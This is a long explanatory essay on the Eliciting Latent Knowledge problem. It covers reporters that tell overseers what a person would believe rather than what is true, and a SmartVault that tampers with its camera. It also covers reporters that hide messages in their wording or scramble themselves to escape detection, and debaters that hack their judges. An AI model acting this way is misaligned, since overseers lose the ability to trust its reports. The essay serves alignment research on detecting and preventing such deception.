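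Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose contents people wouldn't recognise as concepts at all. Such a model might use correlations that capture something real about the world but don't divide it into parts that anyone has words for. In 2021, researchers who looked inside large language models could recognise some of the computation, but not quite a lot of the rest. This is weak evidence that the models use unfamiliar concepts, since a computation that nobody has recognised yet may still be a familiar one. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that such models mostly use human concepts, and they couldn't say whether this difficulty made up 50% or 5% of the remaining ELK problem.

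Christiano and colleagues do see some hope of getting past it. Suppose aliens who are simulating our universe gave us the program, along with the software that turns its state into video. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but we might need only a few years to work out which parts of it are the chairs and the people, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising the right match in any model, so that they don't have to rely on its being obvious. Without one, people with their new network have excellent forecasts but no way to learn from it whether the diamond is still there. If they train a reporter for it in the ordinary way, they may get another human simulator.

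### One wrong label in 10,000

All of this assumes that the labels contain no mistakes. Suppose there are 10,000 labels, and one is wrong because the footage fooled the labeller. As with a mislabelled plan B, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator misses one. If each mismatch adds one point of loss, the translator's average loss is 0.0001 and the simulator's is zero, so the error breaks the tie in favour of the wrong reporter.

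A random slip wouldn't do this. If the labeller hits the wrong key and nothing in the case could have predicted it, both reporters miss that label. The damage comes from systematic mistakes, which a reporter can learn to predict from what the labeller saw. (A theorem from 2026 concerns learnable mistakes of this sort, and weak-to-strong experiments, which train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, look at how far such mistakes carry over.)

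Avoiding even one systematic mistake takes great care. If each label independently has a one in 10,000 chance of containing such a mistake, a set of 10,000 labels has about a 37% chance of containing none. If the error rate is one in a million, that chance rises to 99%. Christiano and colleagues discuss collecting a billion labels with an error rate of one in a billion, and think that realistic levels of care and paranoia could perhaps achieve this. If the errors were independent, such a set would still have about a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake.

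One mistake needn't be fatal, though, if something else about the training favours the direct translator, because the mistakes then have to outweigh that preference. A preference worth five mismatches would outweigh four mistakes but not six. That is why Christiano and colleagues look for such a preference first and leave data quality for later, whereas Yudkowsky, whose example is a scarf labelled as a strawberry, emphasised the labels most. Looking for the preference first makes sense, because nobody can say how clean the labels need to be without knowing how strong the preference is.

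Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies, one of which is to penalise the reporter only for errors that people are confident about. The designers generate an alternative to each answer, and the reporter loses a point only if a person judges its answer to be unambiguously worse. An honest answer is therefore not penalised in a doubtful case. This method works less well when the answers are probabilities. If the reporter said there was a 10% chance that the diamond stayed where it was, and it did stay, a person can't tell from that one case whether 10% was clearly a worse answer than 90%, so the designers would need to sample many outcomes from the predictor.

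AI critics could help with labels that people are wrongly confident about. Before a person labels plan B, a critic would point out that an old recording would produce the same footage, and the person might then decline to answer. A system that can predict both what will happen and what the person will conclude should find fairly easily where the two differ. The designers would lose some labels, but that is acceptable as long as enough confident ones remain. Christiano and colleagues admit that a sufficiently sophisticated critic might make people doubt anything, and they hope that debate or amplification would protect against that.

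The designers could also look for the few labels that matter most. If a handful of mistakes decides which reporter they get, those examples should have an unusually large effect on the trained model's answers where the two reporters disagree. The designers can estimate each example's effect from the gradient of the loss, then discard the examples with the largest effects or relabel them more carefully. Relabelling seems safer, because examples that push the model strongly towards honesty would also have large effects and could be discarded by mistake.

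Finally, people make fewer labeling mistakes if the reporter can learn from fewer labels. But the usual ways to reduce the number of labels are risky here. Letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor could help it learn faster, but could also give it a ready-made model of how people think.

### What AI assistance does for human judges

Several of these remedies need people to know when they are right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this in two studies. In one, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban, then discussed them with a language model. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Reading the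 model's arguments for both sides first gave no overall advantage, though it seemed to help on the questions the model had got wrong. In the other study, people checked a model's long answers by researching online, and became more confident in the answers even when they were false.

A set of 10,000 labels that was 71% accurate would contain 2,900 mistakes. Many of them would be learnable, because the discussion moved people towards the model's answer, raising the average probability they gave it from 53% to 81%. These questions were deliberately difficult, and designers who could choose their own questions would choose easier ones. But they would have to judge which cases were easy, and the online research made people surer of false answers.

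Debate has done better, at least with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few of them would know about. About half started with a false belief about the topic. In the basic version, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single AI adviser arguing for one assigned answer didn't help. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

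Those gains are real, but 57.6% isn't far above a coin toss. Confidence also helped identify correct judgments, though not nearly well enough for the remedy that relies on it. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained. Filtering 10,000 labels this way would leave 2,760, of which 690 would be wrong.

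Using weaker AI models as judges would be cheaper, but the results were mixed. When no beliefs were planted, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read the debates, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Debate may also help least when people start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate about COVID-19 claims improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% for sceptical judges, who had misjudged the claims at first. If that holds more widely, debate would remove the fewest mistakes where people share a false belief, and those are the mistakes a human simulator can copy.

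Training a model with debate raises a further problem, because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when another AI gave the scores, debate made a model less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly. But it also says that debaters hack the judge by default unless the designers restrict them, and that debate training costs more than ordinary training. The gap between judge and debater also matters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared several oversight methods in 2025 and found that all of them succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using such methods in production.

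These results bear on an assumption that Christiano and colleagues granted for the sake of argument, that AI assistants can reliably improve human judgment. So far assistants have helped somewhat, but much less than the strategy needs. The results don't test the counterexamples about computation and ontology mismatch, because the experimenters in the studies with human judges already knew the right answers, and the debaters in the 507-person study could make their case in turns of 100 words. An experiment on computation would need a predictor whose skill nobody had yet explained, and would measure how much computation the assistants used before people could label the predictor's hardest cases. An experiment on ontology mismatch would need a model that forecasts well with no variable for the thing people ask about, and an independent way to check the answer. A small artificial world like the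 Game of Life could provide both, because experimenters can look at every cell.

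## Whether a penalty during training can favour the true state

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, the designers can look at their parameters and computations, which differ even when the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training question. If the human simulator needs something that the direct translator doesn't, a penalty on that thing would make training favour the translator.

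Machine learning researchers call such a penalty a regularizer. Training then minimises this sum instead of the loss on the answers alone:

total loss = answer loss + λ × regularizer

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts toward the total loss. Christiano and colleagues use 0.1 in their pseudocode. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have an answer loss of zero, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower total loss, however small the difference.

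If the footage fooled the labeller in one case out of 10,000, the direct translator's regularizer has to be lower than the simulator's by more than 0.001 when λ is 0.1. A larger λ would allow for more labelling mistakes, but only up to a point. If half the correct answers are "yes", a reporter that always answers "no", and is so simple that its penalty is zero, has a total loss of 0.5. If the direct translator's regularizer is 3, its total loss is 0.3 when λ is 0.1, but 0.6 when λ is 0.2. Training with the larger λ would therefore produce a reporter that answers "no" whatever happens in the vault.

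Christiano and colleagues try five penalties. None works in every case, but each narrows the range of situations in which training would favour the human simulator.

### Penalising complexity

The human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, including their concepts, the connections between them and how people draw inferences. The direct translator only needs a rule for finding each concept among the predictor's variables. This suggests that the translator is simpler, so the first penalty is on complexity. The pseudocode measures complexity as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. Designers could also use early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail.

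The designers could also train a separate reporter for a single question. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes 5,000 units to describe and each translation rule takes 20. A general translator that covers 100 concepts takes 2,000 units. A translator that only answers "Is the diamond in the room?" might need two rules, or 40 units, while a simulator still needs most of its 5,000, because almost anything in the footage could affect a person's answer. A reporter that answers one question has limited use, but the designers could then train a general reporter that has to agree with the narrow one they trust.

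The breaker replies by making the predictor's Bayes net bigger. This can make the translation rules much longer, but it doesn't affect the simulator, whose complexity depends only on how people reason. For example, the rule for counting the people in a room is short if the predictor's variables describe solid bodies, but it gets progressively longer if they describe molecules, atoms or fields. If each rule takes 3,000 units, even the narrow translator needs 6,000, so the penalty favours the simulator.

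Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic, and that it can't go on forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. They think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

The argument for this penalty also assumes that the simulator has to build its own model of people. If it could use the one inside the predictor, as in Christiano's earlier argument, a complexity penalty might favour the wrong reporter from the start. He and his colleagues set this possibility aside in the report on the vault because, even if the designers prevented the reporter from reusing the predictor's model, it could still build its own, and this could still be simpler than translating.

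### A world made of cells

The claim that translating can be penalised more than simulating is easier to examine in the Game of Life, where the rules are exact. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell becomes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The inhabitants see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000.

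Besides the diagonal mover, they recognise an object type called A, which has four live cells and stays still. They also know how objects arise. For example, something "active" emits a diagonal mover on about 2% of steps.

The predictor uses the real rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the cells, discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 100%. The inhabitants reason the same way, but about histories of objects.

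Suppose an A is really a two-by-two square of live cells, and someone asks how likely it is that there is an A at a certain place. Four live cells in a ring around a dead one also stay still, and the counts can't distinguish the ring from the square. Suppose the predictor, based on earlier events, assigns a 20% chance to a square and an 80% chance to a ring.

The direct translator looks up the pattern for A, checks which histories contain it at the right place and time, and adds up their probabilities. It answers 20%. The human simulator reduces each history to its counts and works out what an inhabitant would infer from them. Both histories give the same counts, so if these would make an inhabitant 95% sure of an A, it answers 95%. (An inhabitant might insist that "A" includes rings, so the breaker would need a less debatable case. Both reporters would use the same methods there.)

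The translator has to store the cell pattern for each type of object, while the simulator has to store the inhabitants' rules for how objects behave. Christiano and colleagues consider what happens if the familiar objects are very large. They expect the space needed to store the rules to grow more slowly than the space needed to store a pattern, which grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rule "moves diagonally at speed one", for example, is no longer for a big object than for a small one. As an invented example, suppose that storing a pattern of n cells takes n units and storing the rules takes 1,000 + 10√n.

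| Cells in the pattern | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,316 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 |

The translator is simpler for small objects, but the simulator takes over at about 1,370 cells.

The same is true of computation time. To recognise an object, the translator has to compare every cell in its pattern with the predictor's grid. Christiano and colleagues assume that the inhabitants of a world with large objects would also make coarser observations, so the simulator's computation time grows more slowly than the number of cells.

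The slower growth is an assumption in both cases, and the faster growth isn't guaranteed either. An object made of 10,000 copies of a small motif can be described briefly by giving the motif and instructions for repeating it. The complexity argument therefore works only if there are large objects with no such shortcut. The breaker may assume a world like that, but the example doesn't show that our world is like that.

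### Penalising computation time

The human simulator has to compute what a person would believe about the whole scene before it can answer a single question, whereas the direct translator can read the answer from what the predictor has already computed. The second penalty is therefore based on the time the reporter takes.

This penalty may still favour the translator even when the predictor is big enough to make the first penalty fail. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator could have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question. But the simulator's time can grow too, because finding the best explanation for a piece of footage can take enormous effort, and the simulator has to make as much of that effort as its answers require. The translator uses inferences the predictor has already made, and this advantage may grow as the predictor becomes more powerful.

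Suppose the translator always takes 1,000 steps, while the simulator takes 100 steps on an easy question and 10,000 on a hard one. A penalty on the average number of steps favours the simulator if 5% of the training questions are hard, because it then averages 595 steps, but favours the translator if 10% are hard, because the simulator's average rises to 1,090. The translator is faster on average when more than about 9% of the questions are hard.

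The breaker replies that the training set may not contain enough questions of this kind. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as reading a well-encrypted message without the key, but these may be impossible for the translator too. The designers need questions that are hard for the simulator, much easier for the translator, and still possible to label correctly. Translating also has to save more time than any other change the simulator could make.

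Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a clever training set would do all this, and they say this counterexample leaves much more hope than their previous ones. They would also be happy with less than complete honesty. If translating is useful enough as a shortcut, the fastest reporter will at least contain a direct translator, even if it sometimes ignores the translator's output. They think getting that far might solve the hardest part of the problem.

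*Musings on the Speed Prior*, a reply to the report on the vault, is more sceptical. A strong enough time penalty may favour a table that stores the answer to every training question over both reporters. The table is quick to use but useless for new questions. To rule it out, the designers also need to penalise complexity, which can again favour the simulator when the translator is far more complex. The post's author had found many extra penalties that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a complexity penalty.

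A reader objected that a table isn't always the fastest method. To tell whether a number is odd, a program only needs to look at the last digit, while finding an entry in a table takes longer as the table grows. The author replied that realistic tasks are unlikely to be that easy.

Even a reporter that avoids memorising can learn bad shortcuts. *Musings on the Speed Prior* describes a model that learns how balls bounce in a box. If the balls mostly hit their near neighbours during training, the fast solution is to check only for collisions between neighbours, which fails when the balls mix. A simpler but slower program would check every pair and still work after the balls mix. More varied training examples would reduce the problem, but only if they include the kind of mixing that occurs later.

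Experiments on "double descent" also provide some indirect evidence. In them, a network's performance on new examples is especially poor at about the size where it can just fit its training data, and improves again as the network grows. If smaller networks are faster, a penalty that selects the fastest network to fit the data would select roughly the worst size. As a partial answer, the post's author suggests penalising only depth, the number of layers a computation passes through in sequence, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well. A reader makes the stronger objection that these experiments vary width, which barely changes the speed. The evidence therefore counts against some versions of the penalty at most. The post's author doubts that time penalties alone would solve the problem, but thinks they would probably make systems safer, perhaps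 with some loss of performance.

### Penalising dependence on the finished picture

The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it computes the forecast picture, which is its last step. A reporter that relies on the picture to answer a question about the diamond may therefore be reporting what an observer would believe, so the third penalty discourages reporters from relying on it.

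The penalty counts both the computation needed to produce the variables that the reporter reads and the reporter's own computation. If it counted only the first, a reporter could easily avoid it by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing all the work itself. The pseudocode combines the two by giving the reporter the inputs and the random numbers that the predictor used to pick one possible future, then counting all the computation the reporter does with them. Variables that come late in the process add more to the penalty because the reporter has to compute the earlier ones first.

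Suppose the footage lasts an hour and the predictor works through events in order, using one unit of computation per minute of footage. At minute 10, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. At minute 50, the screen rips and reveals an empty pedestal. The direct translator can report the theft after 10 units. The human simulator needs all 60, because it has to compute whether the viewer will notice anything by the end.

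The penalty would favour the translator here, but it also favours any reporter that can find a reason to stop early. Christiano and colleagues base their counterexample on this.

If training penalizes computation time, a reporter benefits from stopping as soon as it finds an argument that settles the answer. An honest reporter would say that the diamond is safe once it found an argument that the diamond will be in the room. A second reporter would also say so if it found an argument that the viewer will believe the diamond is in the room. Both arguments lead to the right answer in training, because the designers only use cases where the viewer is right. If the second reporter ever finds the argument about the viewer first, it finishes sooner than the honest reporter and gets a lower penalty.

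Now suppose that a very competent robber reaches the camera at minute 5 and makes it show a safe diamond for the rest of the hour. The robber leaves no clues and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Whether the theft can go undetected won't become clear until minute 30, so at minute 5 nobody can say whether it will happen. But the viewer certainly won't believe there has been a theft, because the robber will either steal the diamond undetected or leave it.

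The second reporter stops at minute 5 and reports that the diamond is safe. The translator continues to minute 30, when the robber takes the diamond, and reports that it's gone. The honest answer takes six times as much computation. The designers never include this case in training, and by the time it occurs, they have already selected the reporter that stops early.

The SmartVault itself, rather than a robber, could also tamper with the camera. If its planner scores plans by this reporter's answers, it would tend to favour action sequences that start by tampering with the camera, because those get the answer "the diamond is safe".

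Unlike the original human simulator, this reporter still looks for arguments about the diamond itself, so it contains something close to a direct translator. But it has also learned to end that search for the wrong reason.

### Penalising reporters that work with any predictor

A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If someone rearranged the variables, the translator would produce gibberish, but the human simulator would still work as long as it could find the footage and the actions. The fourth penalty therefore penalises reporters that work with many different predictors.

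Nobody can count all the possible predictors, so Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for the simplest alternative predictor that the reporter could work with. The alternative doesn't have to make good forecasts of real footage, but the reporter's answers about its forecasts have to look plausible to a person. The penalty is then roughly:

complexity of the reporter + complexity of the real predictor − complexity of the simplest alternative

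Suppose the real predictor has a complexity of 1,000, the translator 300 and the simulator 100. An ordinary complexity penalty would favour the simulator. But suppose the simulator would also work with a predictor of complexity 50, while the translator needs one as complex as the real predictor. The translator's penalty is then 300 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 300, and the simulator's is 100 + 1,000 − 50 = 1,050.

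The reasoning is that the translator's parameters are used to answer questions but also describe much of the predictor, just as a dictionary contains a lot of information about the language it translates. The simulator's parameters describe little beyond how people think.

A bad reporter could respond by memorising the predictor. Before each answer, it would check a randomly chosen part of the predictor against its memory. If the part matched, it would answer like the human simulator, and otherwise it would produce nonsense. This reporter works with only one predictor, and the check takes hardly any time. The only substantial extra resource it needs is memory to store the predictor, so the penalty can still favour the translator if the predictor is complicated.

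But a predictor can be enormous and still have a short description. The Game of Life has the same few rules however many cells there are, and a predictor based on atoms could apply the same laws to each one. Suppose the predictor's complexity is only 150 and the translator's is still 300. The memorising reporter's penalty is then about 250, lower than the translator's 300. The plain simulator's penalty is lower still, at 100 + 150 − 50 = 200.

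If the reporter can read the predictor's parameters, it may not need to memorise them. It could store a single number, the predictor's total complexity, and produce nonsense for any less complex predictor. For the complicated predictor in the first calculation, the simplest alternative would then also have a complexity of 1,000, and the simulator's penalty would fall from 1,050 to just over 100.

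Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that a predictor has to model how likely different starting conditions are, as well as the laws of physics. If the room contains people, this includes its whole model of human psychology, which can't be simple. They doubt that this makes the penalty work, because the human simulator describes the human part of the predictor just as well as the translator does, so the translator's advantage has to come from the rest of the predictor. But they say the question isn't completely settled, and they see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is typical.

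### Checking answers against one another

The fifth penalty compares a reporter's answers across many cases, while the previous four can be applied to one case at a time. Suppose the SmartVault takes almost the same actions on two nights, replaying an old recording each time, but the first night's recording includes a clock that shows the wrong time. If the reporter mentions tampering only on the night with the clock, a person might suspect that it reports only what people could notice.

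Christiano and colleagues also work out a subtler test, which looks for a correlation that the human simulator would create. The test again uses plans that repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, a feature they call X. The predictor correctly gives a plan with X a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of stopping the robber. The person can see whether a plan has X but doesn't know that it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%. The predictor and the person both treat tampering and stopping the robber as independent, and either event makes the diamond look safe.

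The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities, so it gives a chance of 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49% that both events happen. The picture looks safe if at least one happens, and the chance of that is 0.49 + 0.01 − 0.0049 = 49.51%, which Christiano and colleagues round to 50%.

The person expects a safe-looking picture only 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 1.99% of the time. If they see one, the probability of each explanation, tampering or the SmartVault stopping the robber, rises to 0.01/0.0199, or about 50%. The probability that both happened is 0.0001/0.0199, or about 0.5%.

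The human simulator applies this reasoning to the predictor's forecasts, in which the diamond looks safe 49.51% of the time. If the diamond doesn't look safe, there was no tampering and the robber wasn't stopped. The simulator therefore assigns each of these events a probability of about 0.4951 × 0.5025 = 24.9%, and both together a probability of about 0.4951 × 0.005025 = 0.25%.

| Among plans with feature X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
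|---|---|---|
| Tampering and robber stopped | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Robber stopped only | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |

Christiano and colleagues print 0.5% for the simulator's chance of both, which appears to be a slip. That is the person's probability after seeing a safe-looking picture, and it still needs multiplying by the roughly 50% chance of such a picture. They do this correctly for tampering in a footnote, where they multiply 50% by 50% to get 25%. Correcting the figure makes the test slightly stronger. (They also print 0.5% for the translator, but there it is just 0.49% rounded.)

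If the simulator's two events were independent, both would happen in 0.249 × 0.249 = 6.2% of cases, or about 619 of 10,000 plans with X. The simulator would report both in about 25 of them, roughly 25 times fewer. The translator would report both in about 49, which is exactly what independence predicts for it.

Under these assumptions, the simulator's probability of both events, divided by what independence predicts, equals the person's probability of a safe-looking picture divided by the predictor's. Here that ratio is 1.99/49.51, or about 1/25, which explains the factor of 25. The simulator makes the two events occur together less often than independence predicts if the person expects too few safe-looking pictures, and more often if the person expects too many. The designers can find out which case applies by running the predictor on many inputs, and then penalise the correlation that a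 simulator would produce.

The real events might not be independent, since the SmartVault could have the resources to do only one of them. The translator would then also report a negative correlation. Christiano and colleagues say that the simulator's correlation would still be more negative as long as the person expected too few safe-looking pictures. The test also requires the person to notice X, which they admit could take a lot of work.

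To pass, a bad reporter can start with the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that would reveal it, and adjust the answers to remove them while leaving the forecast footage unchanged. It could even overcorrect and look more consistent than the direct translator, because people make systematic mistakes and honest answers will sometimes conflict with what they expect. Christiano and colleagues have very little idea whether this last problem is fatal to such tests.

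Cheating might still be too slow to be worthwhile. The bad reporter has to identify where the person's expectations are wrong, and the obvious way to do that is to run the predictor on many inputs. If the designers choose the comparisons at random, preparing for only a few won't be enough. Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result about interactive proofs, in which someone with limited computing power questions more powerful provers. The questioner can verify many more claims by asking two provers who can't communicate, because neither knows what the other was asked and their answers have to be consistent.

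The breaker replies with a model of intermediate size. Suppose the person's net has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N, and the predictor has size 10¹² × N. If the intermediate model's answer differs from the person's, the person is probably wrong, so the reporter can find many of the person's errors without running the predictor. If running a model takes time in proportion to its size, a million runs of the intermediate model take two millionths as long as one run of the predictor.

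This argument shows how a bad reporter might pass the checks with little computation, but it depends on an intermediate model that finds the right errors. Christiano and colleagues call their argument very far from watertight and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the translator a large speed advantage.

### Combining the penalties

The penalties on computation time and inconsistency are the only two for which Christiano and colleagues give no decisive counterexample. The two complement each other, because consistency checks could supply the hard problems that a penalty on time needs. Christiano and colleagues first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss at all that favoured the translator. By the end of their report, they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure that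 there was a fundamental difficulty.

That optimism seems reasonable for simple cases, but these arguments are all about which reporter has the lowest total loss, and gradient descent may not find that reporter. A reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that how likely a circuit is to arise from a network's random initial weights matters most. On this view, even a simple or fast reporter will have little influence if those weights rarely produce it.

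Christiano and colleagues' main hope for combining penalties is to make use of the robber counterexample. If the best reporter under several penalties contains a translator and some shortcuts, the designers could try to remove the shortcuts. They wouldn't know the shortcuts in advance, so they would learn both the translator and the shortcuts through imitative generalization, the search for ideas that help people predict well. They would then use only the translator to answer real questions. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for the best bad reporter to have this form.

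They also suggest a way to make the translator itself shorter. Suppose the predictor's variables describe quarks. Rather than spell out which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, the reporter could store a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle. A search would then look for a rule that fits those facts, and everything else that people know about diamonds would serve as a check on the result. But the search might come back with the rule "whatever a person would call a diamond", so the designers still need a way to exclude the human simulator. (Others have tried too: the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a prize contest in early 2022.)

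A newer method changes the training conditions instead. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and makes its answers depend on that quality. In use, the model is supposed to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator, which requires extending a trend beyond the best oversight used in training. A breaker could reply that the trend might lead to what a more patient and better-informed person would believe rather than to the truth. Such a person would still miss tampering that relied on something no human understands.

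If someone had to use a powerful system before these questions were settled, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that isn't a direct translator will probably give the answer a person would give, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if it comes from only one reporter. If each of five reporters had an independent 30% chance of being a direct translator, the chance that at least one was would be 83%. The chances wouldn't really be independent, because a large enough predictor could defeat several penalties at once. The method also stops working if the designers reward reporters for disagreeing or raising alarms, since an unusual answer would then no longer be evidence that anything had happened in the vault.

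## The prize contest of 2022 and the objections to the example

Christiano and colleagues ended their report without a solution, but with two penalties that they couldn't decisively defeat. The Alignment Research Center then invited other people to play the builder and offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies it received before 15 February 2022.

An entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample ARC had already published, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it. ARC reserved the top prize for an idea it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

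Together, the published counterexamples gave nine features of a world where the problem is very hard. For example, translating the predictor's variables can be arbitrarily complicated in that world while imitating a person is easy, and a person can see no similarity between undetectable tampering and the kind that leaves traces. ARC advised anyone proposing a penalty to imagine at least one world with all nine features and check that the penalty favoured the direct translator in it. ARC also suspected that better data would never be enough.

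ARC wanted ideas from the contest, but according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, it ran the contest mostly to find researchers to hire. At the time, ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC warned against reading much into who won, because many of its decisions were fuzzy and its standards shifted slightly halfway through.

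### Rewarding answers that differ when the pictures don't

Because the human simulator can't distinguish two worlds that produce the same picture, some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state.

ARC replied that a bad reporter can vary its answers at random. It uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would think fits the picture. Suppose a picture leaves the person completely unsure, and the diamond is there in 500 of 1,000 cases with that picture. The direct translator answers "yes" 500 times and is always right. The random reporter also answers "yes" about 500 times, so a reward for variety would score the two about the same, even though the random reporter is right only about half the time.

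A better version rewards answers that help another AI, which might have to use them to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random answers help much less. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. The answers to twenty such yes-or-no questions, whether or not they are true, can encode any of about a million messages.

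Entrants tried to block this by removing variation in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The breaker then needs details that the reporter can make up without contradicting anything else, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The designers could avoid asking about the moon, but tampering also leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering occurred. ARC considered the existence of such details a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make it. Proposals that the simpler trick defeated received honorable mentions.

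Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, each time putting a fake screen in front of the camera. This takes one second the first time and half as long each time after that. The tenth screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames, so the viewer misses it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", so a penalty on sudden switches would catch it.

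The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly but may represent a huge change in the vault. The direct translator's answers would then change more abruptly than the simulator's. ARC hadn't found a definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

### Imaginary sensors and experiments

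The designers could install an extra sensor, keep it secret from the reporter and check whether the reporter's answers agree with it. But the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that the reporter might learn to predict the readings of every sensor and then answer as a person who had seen them all would. It may be able to work out where the extra sensors are with little computation, and when in doubt it can assume that a sensor exists.

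A more ambitious proposal is to train a model on many randomly chosen sensors, so that it can predict what any sensor would show from a description of that sensor. The owner could then ask for the view from a camera that nobody installed. A reader commenting on the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its report suggested something similar, a model that searches for the extra sensor that would most alarm a human reviewer.

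Xu gave two reasons why that might fail. First, the model might consider only the kinds of sensor it was trained on, and a clever enough robber could fool all of those. Second, even a person with every possible reading might not understand them. If somebody put microscopic machines in a guard's brain, a perfect scan would show them, but the owner might not know why they mattered.

Ramana Kumar suggested asking for experiments instead. After the SmartVault acts, a model proposes an experiment a person could do, and scores a point if the person confidently predicts the wrong result. If the model can't find such an experiment, the action probably involved no trickery. Xu objected that a very knowledgeable model could always find one, for instance by telling the person to mix 1,000 chemicals that unexpectedly form a self-replicating protein, so every plan would look like a trick. The designers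 could rule out complicated experiments, but it might take a complicated one to tell a fake diamond from a real one.

These proposals would make tampering much harder in practice, but they have the same problem as the second camera. They give the owner more observations, and the owner still has to infer the true state from them.

### Reporters that can't model people

A human simulator must contain a model of how people think, so perhaps the designers could look for that model and penalise it. They might train another network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity. If that network succeeds, the reporter probably contains too much information about people.

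ARC's counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. Cryptographers study ways to rewrite a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can learn anything useful from its code, and many of them think a very strong form of this is possible. A scrambled simulator would give the person's answers but wouldn't help a network predict people. It would be more complicated than the plain simulator, but still simpler than the direct translator if translating is complicated enough.

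This argument does not explain why training would scramble a simulator by accident. The penalty itself is a reason, because training would favour any simulator that needed little computation and happened to escape the penalty. ARC also notes that much weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat the proposals it received.

Some entrants compressed the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter, which they left unchanged. The compressed version should contain enough information to answer questions about the vault but not enough to reconstruct the picture. The breaker replies that the compression could itself use a human simulator and keep only what a person would conclude. ARC wasn't sure that anyone could compute such a compression, and expected the best practical one to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

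### Growing the reporter with the predictor

Many machine learning researchers expect that a system trained to be honest while it's weak will stay honest as it gets stronger, because staying honest takes smaller changes than becoming dishonest. Several entrants built on this idea by proposing to train a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last and with its own reporter, and to penalise the difference between one reporter and the next.

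Suppose adapting the translator to the next predictor takes 50 units of complexity and adding a human simulator takes 500. Then the reporter stays honest at every step, even if the final translator is far more complex than a simulator. Of the strategies in the contest, this strategy seems the closest to how companies develop AI systems, since they build new models on what they learned from older ones.

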